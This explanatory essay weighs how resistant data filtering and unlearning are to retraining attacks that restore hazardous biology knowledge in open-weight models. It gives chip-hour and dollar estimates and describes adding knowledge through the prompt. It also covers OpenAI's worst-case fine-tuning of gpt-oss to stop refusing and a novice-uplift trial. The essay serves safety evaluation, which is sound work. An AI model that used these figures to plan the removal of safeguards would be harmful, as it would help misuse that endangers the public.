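During pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues measured about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each chip. Their software repeated some calculations to save memory, which raised the operations per parameter per token from 6 to 8.32, so the useful rate was about 4 × 10¹⁴ per second. At that rate, the retraining takes one chip about 31,000 seconds, or just under nine hours.

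In practice the attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, which costs about $100 at the assumed price. Full recovery would cost more, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run many more, and ten times their budget is only about $1,000.

They expect suitable text to be the scarcer input. Based on what WMDP cost to make, they estimate that good retraining data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. Genuinely hazardous material might be even harder to assemble. This is a guess, and Casper and colleagues also consider it unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be.

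Filtering and unlearning also differ more clearly in the data an attacker needs than in the compute. Cutting the number of steps to a tenth saves an attacker about $90. But an attacker needs specialist text to retrain the filtered models, while Wikipedia articles were enough to undo circuit breaking. A report on security should therefore state the kind and amount of text needed for recovery first, and then the number of steps.

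Larger models cost more to retrain, though not always in proportion to their size. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters that uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token. Its developers pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. Using the same formula and chip speed:

| Model and retraining budget | Operations | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
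| *Deep Ignorance* model, 300 million tokens | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 9 |
| Beam, 300 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 29 |
| Beam, 13 billion tokens (the same share of pretraining) | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 1,270 |

These are ideal figures, and nobody knows which budget is right for a filtered model of Beam's size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a share of pretraining compute, so the last row may be too high. Even that row is less than $4,000, or perhaps $15,000 if real training is again four times slower.

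Memory may be a bigger obstacle. At 16 bits each, Beam's weights take up about a terabyte, roughly seven times what one of the chips used in the *Deep Ignorance* attacks can hold, and training all of them takes several times more memory. An attacker therefore needs many linked chips and people who can run them, although training a small adapter takes less. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open models is mainly a risk from well-resourced groups, at least until one of those groups shares an altered copy. Pretraining a large model from scratch also costs much more. By the same formula, a model like Beam takes over 2 million chip-hours, or about $7 million, so a high recovery cost could add more security than it does for a small model.

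### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of restoring it to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking was a better defence here, because models treated with it often failed even with the abstract. But no defence, alone or combined with others, withstood retraining when the researchers also supplied the abstract. The amount of retraining needed without such help can therefore overstate the effort an attacker needs.

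How much recovered knowledge adds to risk depends on what a search engine already provides. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can find the hazardous information by searching, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts search their own field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. They know of no one who has tested this in large models.

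A tester could give the same search tool and the same realistic tasks to a filtered model, a copy of it retrained to recover the knowledge, and an otherwise identical unfiltered model. If the filtered model did as well as the other two, an attacker would gain almost nothing by recovering the knowledge, regardless of the recovery cost. If it did much worse, the recovery cost would still matter.

### Fixing the budget instead of the score

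Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fixed the attacker's resources and measured the resulting capability, whereas a relearning test fixes a target score and measures the cost of reaching it. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, could collect specialist data and could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not train such a model from scratch.

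Wallace and colleagues trained the model to stop refusing requests and to work on biology problems with a web browser. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the trained model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. It also scored below the expert baseline at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On outside tests, it did about as well as o3 and 3–5 points better than an open model from DeepSeek that could also browse. They concluded that releasing the model might add slightly to the biological capability already available, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

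This design suits a release decision better than a recovery cost does, because it doesn't matter whether the training elicited knowledge or taught it. The result still depends on how good the attack was. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that putting back the documents OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining might have raised the scores. They also didn't retrain the rival open models. That probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't undermine their conclusion that the added risk was small.

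If a new model is compared only with those already available, a series of releases could each add little and still reach a dangerous level together, as proponents of this comparison acknowledge. If ten models in a row each scored 2 points above the best before them, every one might pass, although the last would be 20 points above the starting level.

Such tests are not yet routine. Casper and colleagues, whose survey mostly covers models from 2025, know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They add that no standard procedure exists and that researchers measure attacks in different units, including tokens, steps, compute and effort. In a framework from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues now call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before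 an open release. But they define their attacker tiers by skill and equipment, without giving a number of steps, tokens or dollars for each.

OpenAI's assumption at least gives a rough figure. At $3 per chip-hour, $1 million buys about 330,000 chip-hours, nearly 10,000 times what the *Deep Ignorance* attacks used. A model could easily pass a test at the smaller budget and fail one at the larger, so a claim that it "resists retraining" means little unless it states the budget. A budget set in dollars would also need regular revision, because the same money tends to buy more computing each year and the released weights stay public.

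### What a restored score is worth

Even a well-measured recovery cost is usually the cost of restoring a test score, and test scores can be a poor measure of practical ability. On the text questions in a test of practical virology, Beam scored 52%, compared with 21.1% for human experts. Reflection cautions that this result doesn't show whether the model can improve anyone's work in a laboratory.

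The best public evidence on that question is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

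Models of that generation already outscored experts on biology benchmarks, but the novices had trouble using them. In the cloning task, for example, the models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. A retrained model that regains its WMDP score may therefore be of little practical help to a novice.

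However, the trial doesn't show that recovered knowledge is harmless, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They also warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, and an attacker with some training could probably get more out of them than a beginner.

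Partial progress may be a more sensitive measure. For 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of participants reached the stage with language models than without them. A similar trial could compare people using an unlearned model with people using a retrained copy to estimate how much the recovered knowledge helps in practice. But that trial would take months and well over a hundred participants, while researchers can run a benchmark after every few training steps.
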